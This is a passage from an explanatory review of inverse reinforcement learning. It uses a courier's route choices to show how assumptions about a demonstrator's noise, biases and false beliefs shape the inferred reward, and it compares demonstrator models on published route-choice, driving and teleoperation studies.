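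An optimal courier takes the short route every time whether w is 20 or 40, while a Boltzmann courier with β = 1 takes it on 95% of trips when w is 20 and 73% when w is 40. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with one state and two actions, Boltzmann behaviour identifies the reward completely while optimal behaviour reveals nothing about it.

Systematic errors can have the same effect. Suppose a courier never chooses carelessly but believes that the risk of a fall is 20% instead of 10%. To this courier, the short route looks better by 5 − 0.2w, which is 1 if w is 20 and −3 if w is 40. The courier takes the short route in the first case and the long route in the second, so one trip distinguishes the two values of w.

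Chan and colleagues found an example of this in a driving simulator. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preference for speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The observer's average score was 1.383 with the first driver, almost exactly that of an even guess among the four candidate rewards, and improved to 0.690 with the second. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

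Whether a demonstrator's bias helps in inferring the reward depends on which rewards are plausible to begin with. The courier who believes the risk is 20% switches routes at w = 25 instead of 50, so the chosen route distinguishes w = 20 from w = 40, which an accurate courier's choice would not. If the candidates were 30 and 60, the biased courier would take the long route in either case, and only the accurate courier's choice would reveal w.

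The observer also has to know the bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Chan and colleagues simulated all their demonstrators, partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the inferred reward against it. An observer who thought the pessimistic courier was accurate would see the courier take the long route when w = 40, conclude that w was above 50, and recommend the worse route.

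## How does one choose a model for a given domain?

A courier who underestimates the risk of a fall can behave the same way as one who knows the risk and minds falling less, so recorded behavior alone can't show which demonstrator model is right. A researcher can still rule out many models by asking a series of questions and then testing the models that remain. The first question is what the reward will be used for, because the answer determines how many of the other questions matter.

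### What is the reward for?

If a machine only has to act as the demonstrator does, in the same conditions, it may not need a demonstrator model. Behaviour cloning trains a program to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, without inferring a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that behaviour cloning predicted people's actions better than every reward-learning method tested, in both a street-crossing game and a driving game.

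Predicting how people will respond to a change is harder, unless the data already include similar changes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so past sales can't show directly how buyers would react to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what buyers would do under different tax rates. Their model predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

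An inferred reward that absorbs the demonstrator's false belief can be good enough for this kind of prediction. An observer who mistakes the courier with w = 180.7 for one with accurate beliefs and w = 36.1 still predicts every choice correctly, unless the change corrects the courier's false belief, for example if the city puts up signs stating the true risk.

The most demanding purpose is to compute the best behaviour for the demonstrator, perhaps in a new environment, because the researcher then has to separate what the demonstrator wants from their mistakes.

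### Drawing up a shortlist

The next step is to identify how people in the domain make mistakes, using evidence other than the choices the model has to explain. A joystick that responds late, a clinic where staff are rushed and a map with a missing road each suggest a different model before any model is fitted.

How long the cause of an error lasts matters, as well as how often the error occurs. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of IRL for several interacting agents, Bergerson (2021) distinguishes noise from bias and classes rain that spoils every player's passes in a football match as noise. The rain is random from one match to the next, but within a match all the errors share that cause, so a Boltzmann model would wrongly treat each spoiled pass as independent evidence about what the players wanted.

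Jarrett and colleagues list which kinds of error each family of methods can represent. Maximum entropy IRL, for instance, allows for random actions and for a cost of departing from a default, but not for false beliefs about how the world works or biased interpretation of new information. This list helps rule out models that can't represent an error known to occur in the domain. The model that allows the most kinds of error isn't necessarily best, because each extra parameter must be estimated from data.

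The researcher should check whether the data vary in the ways needed to estimate the model's parameters. Estimating β requires choices with different amounts at stake. Risk attitudes have to be estimated from choices with different probabilities, discounting from choices with different delays, and planning depth from problems of varying difficulty. If the data lack the relevant variation, the researcher can collect more, or fix the parameter and report how the results depend on its value.

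Variation isn't always enough to identify a parameter. One check is to look for two parameters that can change together without changing any prediction, as w and the believed risks can.

The choice also depends on which errors the intended use can tolerate. As the robustness theorems showed, a wrong β can leave the best policy unchanged, while a wrong belief about transitions can reverse it. Refining β therefore helps little unless the researcher is fairly sure that people know the risks, and even then a crude model of their noise can be enough.

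The next consideration is computing time, because the program has to solve the decision problem again for each candidate reward. Rawat and Rust note that one round of value iteration takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Policy iteration needs fewer rounds, but each takes on the order of |S|³ operations. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the work per round by about four for value iteration and eight for policy iteration. Richer demonstrator models add to the computing time. The model that Kim, Jeong and colleagues propose trains a separate policy for each of four planning depths and takes 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per round as the standard method. The extra time may be worthwhile, but it could instead be used for repeated checks on a simpler model.

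The last consideration is the harm from a wrong reward, which can overturn a choice based on fit. If a navigation app learns a slightly wrong reward, drivers lose a few minutes and can ignore its advice. If the courier's employer gets w wrong, the courier either loses a little time or gets hurt, depending on the direction of the error. When the losses are this uneven, even an unlikely demonstrator model deserves attention if it implies a serious loss.

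### The courier at a second junction

Suppose the courier also passes a second junction, where the short route saves 12 minutes but carries a 30% chance of a fall. The table below shows the choices each model predicts there, using the w it infers from an 80% share at the first junction. β is 1 except where stated. The last column gives the short route's average advantage in minutes at the true risk, counting each fall as w minutes.

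| Fitted model | Inferred w | Predicted share of short trips | True advantage of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 36.1 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 22.3 | 0.93 | 5.3 |
| Counts only the worst 20% | 7.2 | 0.99 | 9.8 |
| Overlooks the danger on half of trips | 45.7 | 0.58 | −1.7 |
| Counts four lanes separately | 50 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| Believes one fifth of the true risk | 180.7 | 0.76 | −42.2 |

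The model in the fifth row treats four near-identical lanes at the first junction as separate options, as in the earlier example. The second junction has no such duplicates, so the distorted w produces a very different prediction there.

Twenty trips at the second junction would be enough to reject several of these models. If the courier takes the short route on 15 of them, the odds are about 30 to 1 for β = 1 over β = 0.5, and more than 300,000 to 1 for β = 1 over the worst-20% model. The odds are less than 4 to 1 for β = 1 over the model in which the courier overlooks the danger on half of trips. If β = 1 is correct, it would take about 40 trips on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against that model.

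These odds assume that the 80% at the first junction is exact. With only ten trips there, the estimate of w at β = 1 has a standard error of about 8, and moving w by one standard error in either direction gives a predicted share at the second junction anywhere from 0.23 to 0.97. After 1,000 trips, that range would be 0.72 to 0.80. The observer may therefore need many more trips at the first junction before trusting a comparison at the second.

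No number of trips at the two junctions can distinguish the model in the first row from the one in the last, because both predict a share of 0.76. But the courier should take the short route if w = 36.1 and avoid it if w = 180.7.

### Simulating and recovering

A cheap test, and one that needs no new data from people, is to check whether the fitting procedure would find the right answer if the model were true:

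1. Choose plausible values for the reward and the model's parameters.
2. Simulate as many choices as the real data contain, in the same situations.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the chosen values.
4. Fit the rival models to the same choices and check whether the true one fits best.
5. Repeat for other values, and then simulate from each of the rivals.

The fourth step can reveal problems that the third misses. Suppose the simulated courier overlooks the danger on half of trips and has w = 45.7, so the short route's shares at the two junctions are 0.80 and 0.58. A Boltzmann model with β left free reproduces both shares exactly at β = 1.28 and w = 39.2. With that fitted w, the short route appears better at the second junction, but under the courier's true w the long one is better by 1.7 minutes.

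Two junctions can't test a model with two free parameters, because some choice of parameters will usually fit both. A third junction would help, such as the earlier one where the short route saves 5 minutes but carries a 30% risk. Only the courier who overlooks the danger would keep taking the short route there.

Simulations can also show how much data a study needs. In Banerjee and colleagues' traffic scenes, the estimates of attention took at least 12 minutes of driving to stabilize.

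The test should repeat the whole fitting procedure. In the street-crossing game, Kim, Jeong and colleagues simulated participants and recovered the order in which their planning depth shifted near vehicles, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But they kept the policy for each planning depth fixed and re-estimated only how participants mixed those policies. In the driving game, when they retrained everything from different random starting points, the same measure agreed only weakly between runs (0.17 to 0.28).

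Successful recovery shows that the data could reveal the parameters of someone who follows the model. It can't show that anyone does.

### Predicting under changed conditions

The next test is to predict behaviour that the researcher didn't use for fitting. This held-out data should differ from the fitted data in whatever the models disagree about, such as the risk, the delay, the number of similar routes or how visible the danger is. A random tenth of the courier's trips at the first junction would be a poor choice, because every model in the table already reproduces the 80%.

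Kim, Jeong and colleagues held out 8 of 40 street layouts and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios, and chose them before evaluating any model. Choosing in advance prevents a researcher from picking the split that favours a preferred model. The held-out layouts test whether predictions extend to new layouts in the same game, which is still a modest change.

The way predictions are scored can also affect which model ranks highest. In an appendix to their Overcooked study, Laidlaw and Dragan note that players did nothing on most time steps, so a model could score well mainly by predicting inaction. Once they removed those steps, Boltzmann rationality predicted better than before, although still worse than their own model and behaviour cloning. Their model and behaviour cloning gave similar probabilities to players' actions, but behaviour cloning predicted the exact action slightly more often.

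Random guessing is a useful lower reference point because it shows how hard the task is, and behaviour cloning with plenty of data is a useful upper one because it gives a rough idea of how predictable people are. If a demonstrator model comes close to behaviour cloning in conditions that neither was fitted to, there may be little systematic behaviour left to explain.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that accurate prediction can't show that the inferred reward is correct. For example, the couriers in the first and last rows of the table behave the same way at every junction.

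### Calibrating on known rewards

Tasks with known rewards can separate these two couriers, as the remote-control cart did earlier by fixing the penalty for a fall.

The researcher doesn't always need to know the whole reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Milliken and Hollinger that estimated drivers' expertise from the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable. The courier's choices between safe routes revealed β in the same way.

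Schwarzer and colleagues go further and use known rewards to avoid writing down a demonstrator model at all. They collect recordings of behaviour together with the rewards behind it and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. Given N recordings τ₁ to τ_N from one task, the network minimises the average of

( g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − R(s) )²

over many tasks and states. The function f turns the recordings into a summary of the task, and g uses that summary to predict the reward of any state s. The recordings can be clumsy attempts or even gestures, as long as they contain information about the goal.

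They prove that, with enough data, this gives the best possible predictions on average for the kind of behaviour in the training set. They also report scores close to the maximum on the grid benchmark that Shah and colleagues created with simulated biased planners.

The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way in training and in use. If the training couriers all know the risks, the network will learn to output about 36 for an 80% share, and it will output the same value for a courier who believes the risk is one fifth of its true value. If half the training couriers with that record had w = 36.1 and half had w = 180.7, the network would output 108.4, which is the best guess on average but far from the true value for every courier.

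Calibration can't show that people make the same mistakes outside the calibration task. They may concentrate harder in a game, or take more risks when a fall only loses them points. The inference is safer when the calibration task is closer to the real one, so a robot operator's task should use the same controls and a courier's should use the same streets.

### Models compared on the same data

The largest comparison comes from route choice. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) trained the system that Rawat and Rust cite and fitted several demonstrator models to trips from nine cities, including Cairo, Manila and Manchester.

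Their own model assumes that a traveller chooses noisily for the next H road segments and then follows the best path to the destination. Setting H to zero gives a form of maximum margin planning, setting it to one gives the Boltzmann model used in Bayesian IRL, and removing the limit gives the 2008 maximum entropy model. Researchers can therefore compare the three older models by changing only H. The table shows the percentage of trips for which the predicted route exactly matched the actual one.

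| Assumed model | Driving, linear reward | Driving, largest reward | Two-wheelers, largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Boltzmann | 45.2 | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 | 54.9 |
| Limited horizon | 45.5 | 50.3 | 55.6 |

Maximum margin planning did clearly worse than the others. The three noisy models differed by at most 0.7 percentage points in any column, while replacing the linear reward with the largest one added 4 to 5 points for drivers in every row. Barnes and colleagues describe the limited-horizon model's lead as statistically significant, but they used a lenient threshold (p < 0.122) and tuned their settings in the same cities. On this evidence, someone building a navigation app should spend more effort on the reward than on choosing among noisy models.

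The often-quoted improvement of 16–24% is relative to a baseline of travel times with hand-tuned penalties, which matched 42.7% of car trips in the nine cities. The maximum entropy model with the largest reward already improved on that baseline by 17%. The practical advantage of the limited horizon was speed. The model with a horizon of ten segments trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and also gave the most accurate routes.

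The best choice also depends on how success is measured. For drivers under the limited-horizon model, a reward with a separate value for every road segment matched 49.3% of routes, and a neural network matched 46.3%. But the average negative log-probability of the real routes, where lower is better, was 26.7 for the separate values and 3.6 for the network. The separate values are therefore better for a navigation app, which only needs the best route, while the network would be better for estimating how certain to be about travellers' preferences.

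Some learned rewards can reflect errors in the map rather than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model gave that segment a large positive reward, which corrected the error and improved the directions. The trips also came from people using navigation, who had presumably seen a suggested route, so their choices may partly reflect what the app recommended.

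Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared models of planning on data from 52 people crossing simulated streets and 47 driving on a simulated highway. They built on adversarial IRL, which trains a network to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from a program's, while training the program to make its actions harder to distinguish. The reward is then derived from the network. The table gives the percentage of held-out actions that each model predicted correctly.

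| Model | Crossing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, full horizon | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One limited planning depth | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Mixed depths, same mix throughout an episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Mixed depths, mix depends on the state | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9 | 79.4 |

The two mixed-depth models have the same number of parameters and take the same resources to train, so the difference between them is good evidence that letting the depth vary from moment to moment helps prediction. A simple rule based on the time until a collision also predicted 79.4% of actions on the highway, but only 48.5% at the crossing.

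The full-horizon and state-dependent models inferred fairly similar rewards, even though one predicted better. Their rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving. Repeated runs of the same method correlated only a little better for crossing, at 0.80 to 0.85, and about as well for driving, at 0.83 to 0.88. This is reassuring for anyone who used the simpler model, but both rewards are inferred and could share the same error.

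For robot teleoperation, the joystick study by Jonnavittula and Losey is the most direct comparison of models, and it favoured a restricted choice set. The Lunar Lander study by Reddy and colleagues points instead to false beliefs about the controls. An operator can have both restricted choices and false beliefs, so a researcher should first find out whether the operator could have done better with a correct understanding of the robot.

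The closest equivalent in medicine is a test by Jarrett and colleagues on simulated doctors, in which Bayesian IRL confused two biases. They also point out that disease models often use only two to four states, such as those for dementia and cancer screening. Models this small need little computation, and clinicians can check whether the beliefs in them resemble their own.

Evidence for other domains is thinner. Kim, Jeong and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow that applied a dynamic form of IRL to mouse behaviour. Experimenters can control an animal's food and its experience from birth, which makes it easier to observe learning from the start, though they can't ask the animal what it believes.

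When Horter and colleagues compared fixed and varying β on judgements of language-model answers, they used only simulated labels. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) proposes using IRL to reconstruct the objectives implicit in human feedback, and checking the learned rewards against models of how people infer each other's goals. This check would test whether a reward holds up under different assumptions about the people giving the feedback.

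### Starting points for different domains

The table combines these comparisons with the models from earlier sections. The entries for animals and language models rest more on argument than on tests, and all the entries in the table are candidates that still need checking.

| Domain | Likely error | Candidate model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route choice | Habit, false beliefs about risk, many similar routes | Limited horizon, with similar routes grouped | Trips at different risks and times; any route the app suggested |
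| Driving and crossing streets | Short foresight, overlooked hazards | Planning depth or attention that depends on the situation | The same scene with hazards added or removed, with and without time pressure |
| Robot teleoperation | Misjudged controls, motions the user can't produce | Estimated beliefs about the controls, or a restricted choice set | Tasks with known goals on the same controls |
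| Clinical decisions | Misread tests, reliance on guidelines | Biased beliefs with a default policy | What the doctor knew at each step; the doctor's stated probabilities |
| Animal behaviour | Learning, changing needs | A learner, or a reward that changes over time | The full history, with food and other rewards under control |
| Ratings of language-model answers | Attraction to misleading features | A separate β for each judgement | Repeated ratings, including some with known correct answers |
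| Teaching | Actions chosen to inform | A literal observer first, then a pedagogic one | What the learner already knew |
| Interaction with other people | Misjudging how others reason | Limited depth of reasoning about others | The same person with different partners |

When demonstrators are trying to teach, the simple model used in standard IRL is a reasonable start. *Showing versus Doing* reports that even standard IRL algorithms learned better from people who were trying to teach than from people who were just doing the task.

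For settings where people interact, Bergerson describes a method that infers how many steps ahead each person reasons about what the others expect them to do. The method, which was tested on real drivers merging into traffic, assumes that a person's depth of reasoning stays constant, but the driving data suggested that it fluctuated while two drivers competed to go first. Bergerson also cites simulations of a two-player game in which noisy measurements reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards more when the players competed than when they cooperated. A researcher studying competition therefore needs cleaner data or more of it.

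### Averaging over models

Often no single model is best for everyone, because people differ. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) compared eight models of how people learn to plan. The most common one best described an estimated 25% of participants, twice the 12.5% expected from an even split. The paper claims 95% confidence that this model best describes more people than any other, but reports a probability of 88%. A researcher who applied that model to everyone would be using the wrong one of the eight for about three people in four.

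*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) also found that a family of learning algorithms with different amounts of computing resources explained participants' exploration of unfamiliar options far better than either of two standard strategies applied to everyone.

Instead of choosing one model, an observer can average over several. Writing m for a demonstrator model, the posterior over rewards becomes

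P(R | D) = Σ P(R | D, m) P(m | D), with P(m | D) ∝ P(D | m) P(m).

Here P(D | m) is how well model m predicts the behaviour, averaged over the rewards and parameters that were plausible beforehand. Flexible models have to spread their predictions widely, so this average penalises them automatically. When it is hard to compute, a common approximation is exp(−BIC/2), where

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the highest likelihood the model reaches. With 100 trips, each extra parameter divides a model's weight by 10 unless it improves the fit. The prior P(m) can come from a study of similar people, such as the share of them that each model described best.

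Averaging matters most when the models predict equally well but give different advice. Suppose the employer puts a probability p on the courier believing one fifth of the true risk, and otherwise trusts the Boltzmann model with β = 1. At the second junction, the expected advantage of the short route is

(1 − p) × 1.2 − p × 42.2.

This is negative whenever p is above about 2.7%, so the employer should recommend the long route even if they are 95% sure that the courier knows the risk. The courier's ordinary trips will never change p, so the employer has to estimate it from other evidence about what couriers believe.

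Averaging the models' rewards requires putting them in the same units, which in the courier's case means fixing the penalty for a minute at 1. Otherwise the model with the largest numbers dominates the average. If every candidate is wrong, more data will usually concentrate the weight on whichever one predicts best, which may not be the one with the most accurate reward.

### Widening the set, or asking

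An employer who can't defend any value of p can keep the whole range of rewards consistent with the models that haven't been ruled out, much as feasible-set methods keep every reward within a declared bound. If all six models in the table remain possible, w lies somewhere between 7.2 and 180.7. That range is very wide, but some decisions are the same across all of it. A shortcut that saves 20 minutes at a 10% risk is always worth taking, and one that saves 3 minutes at a 50% risk never is. The employer can give advice in those cases and leave the courier to decide in the others.

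The range also shows that it would help a lot to ask how often the courier expects to fall, because the answer separates the two models that no ordinary trip can separate. Asking whether the courier likes to arrive early would help little, since saving time is already good in all six models. If the employer puts a 10% probability on the false belief, the best advice without asking is to take the long route at the second junction. In the likelier case that the courier knows the risk, this wastes 1.2 minutes per trip. A reliable answer about falls would therefore save about one minute per trip on average.

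People may misreport what they expect, so the employer should check the courier's answer as before, by telling the courier the true risk and seeing whether their choices change.
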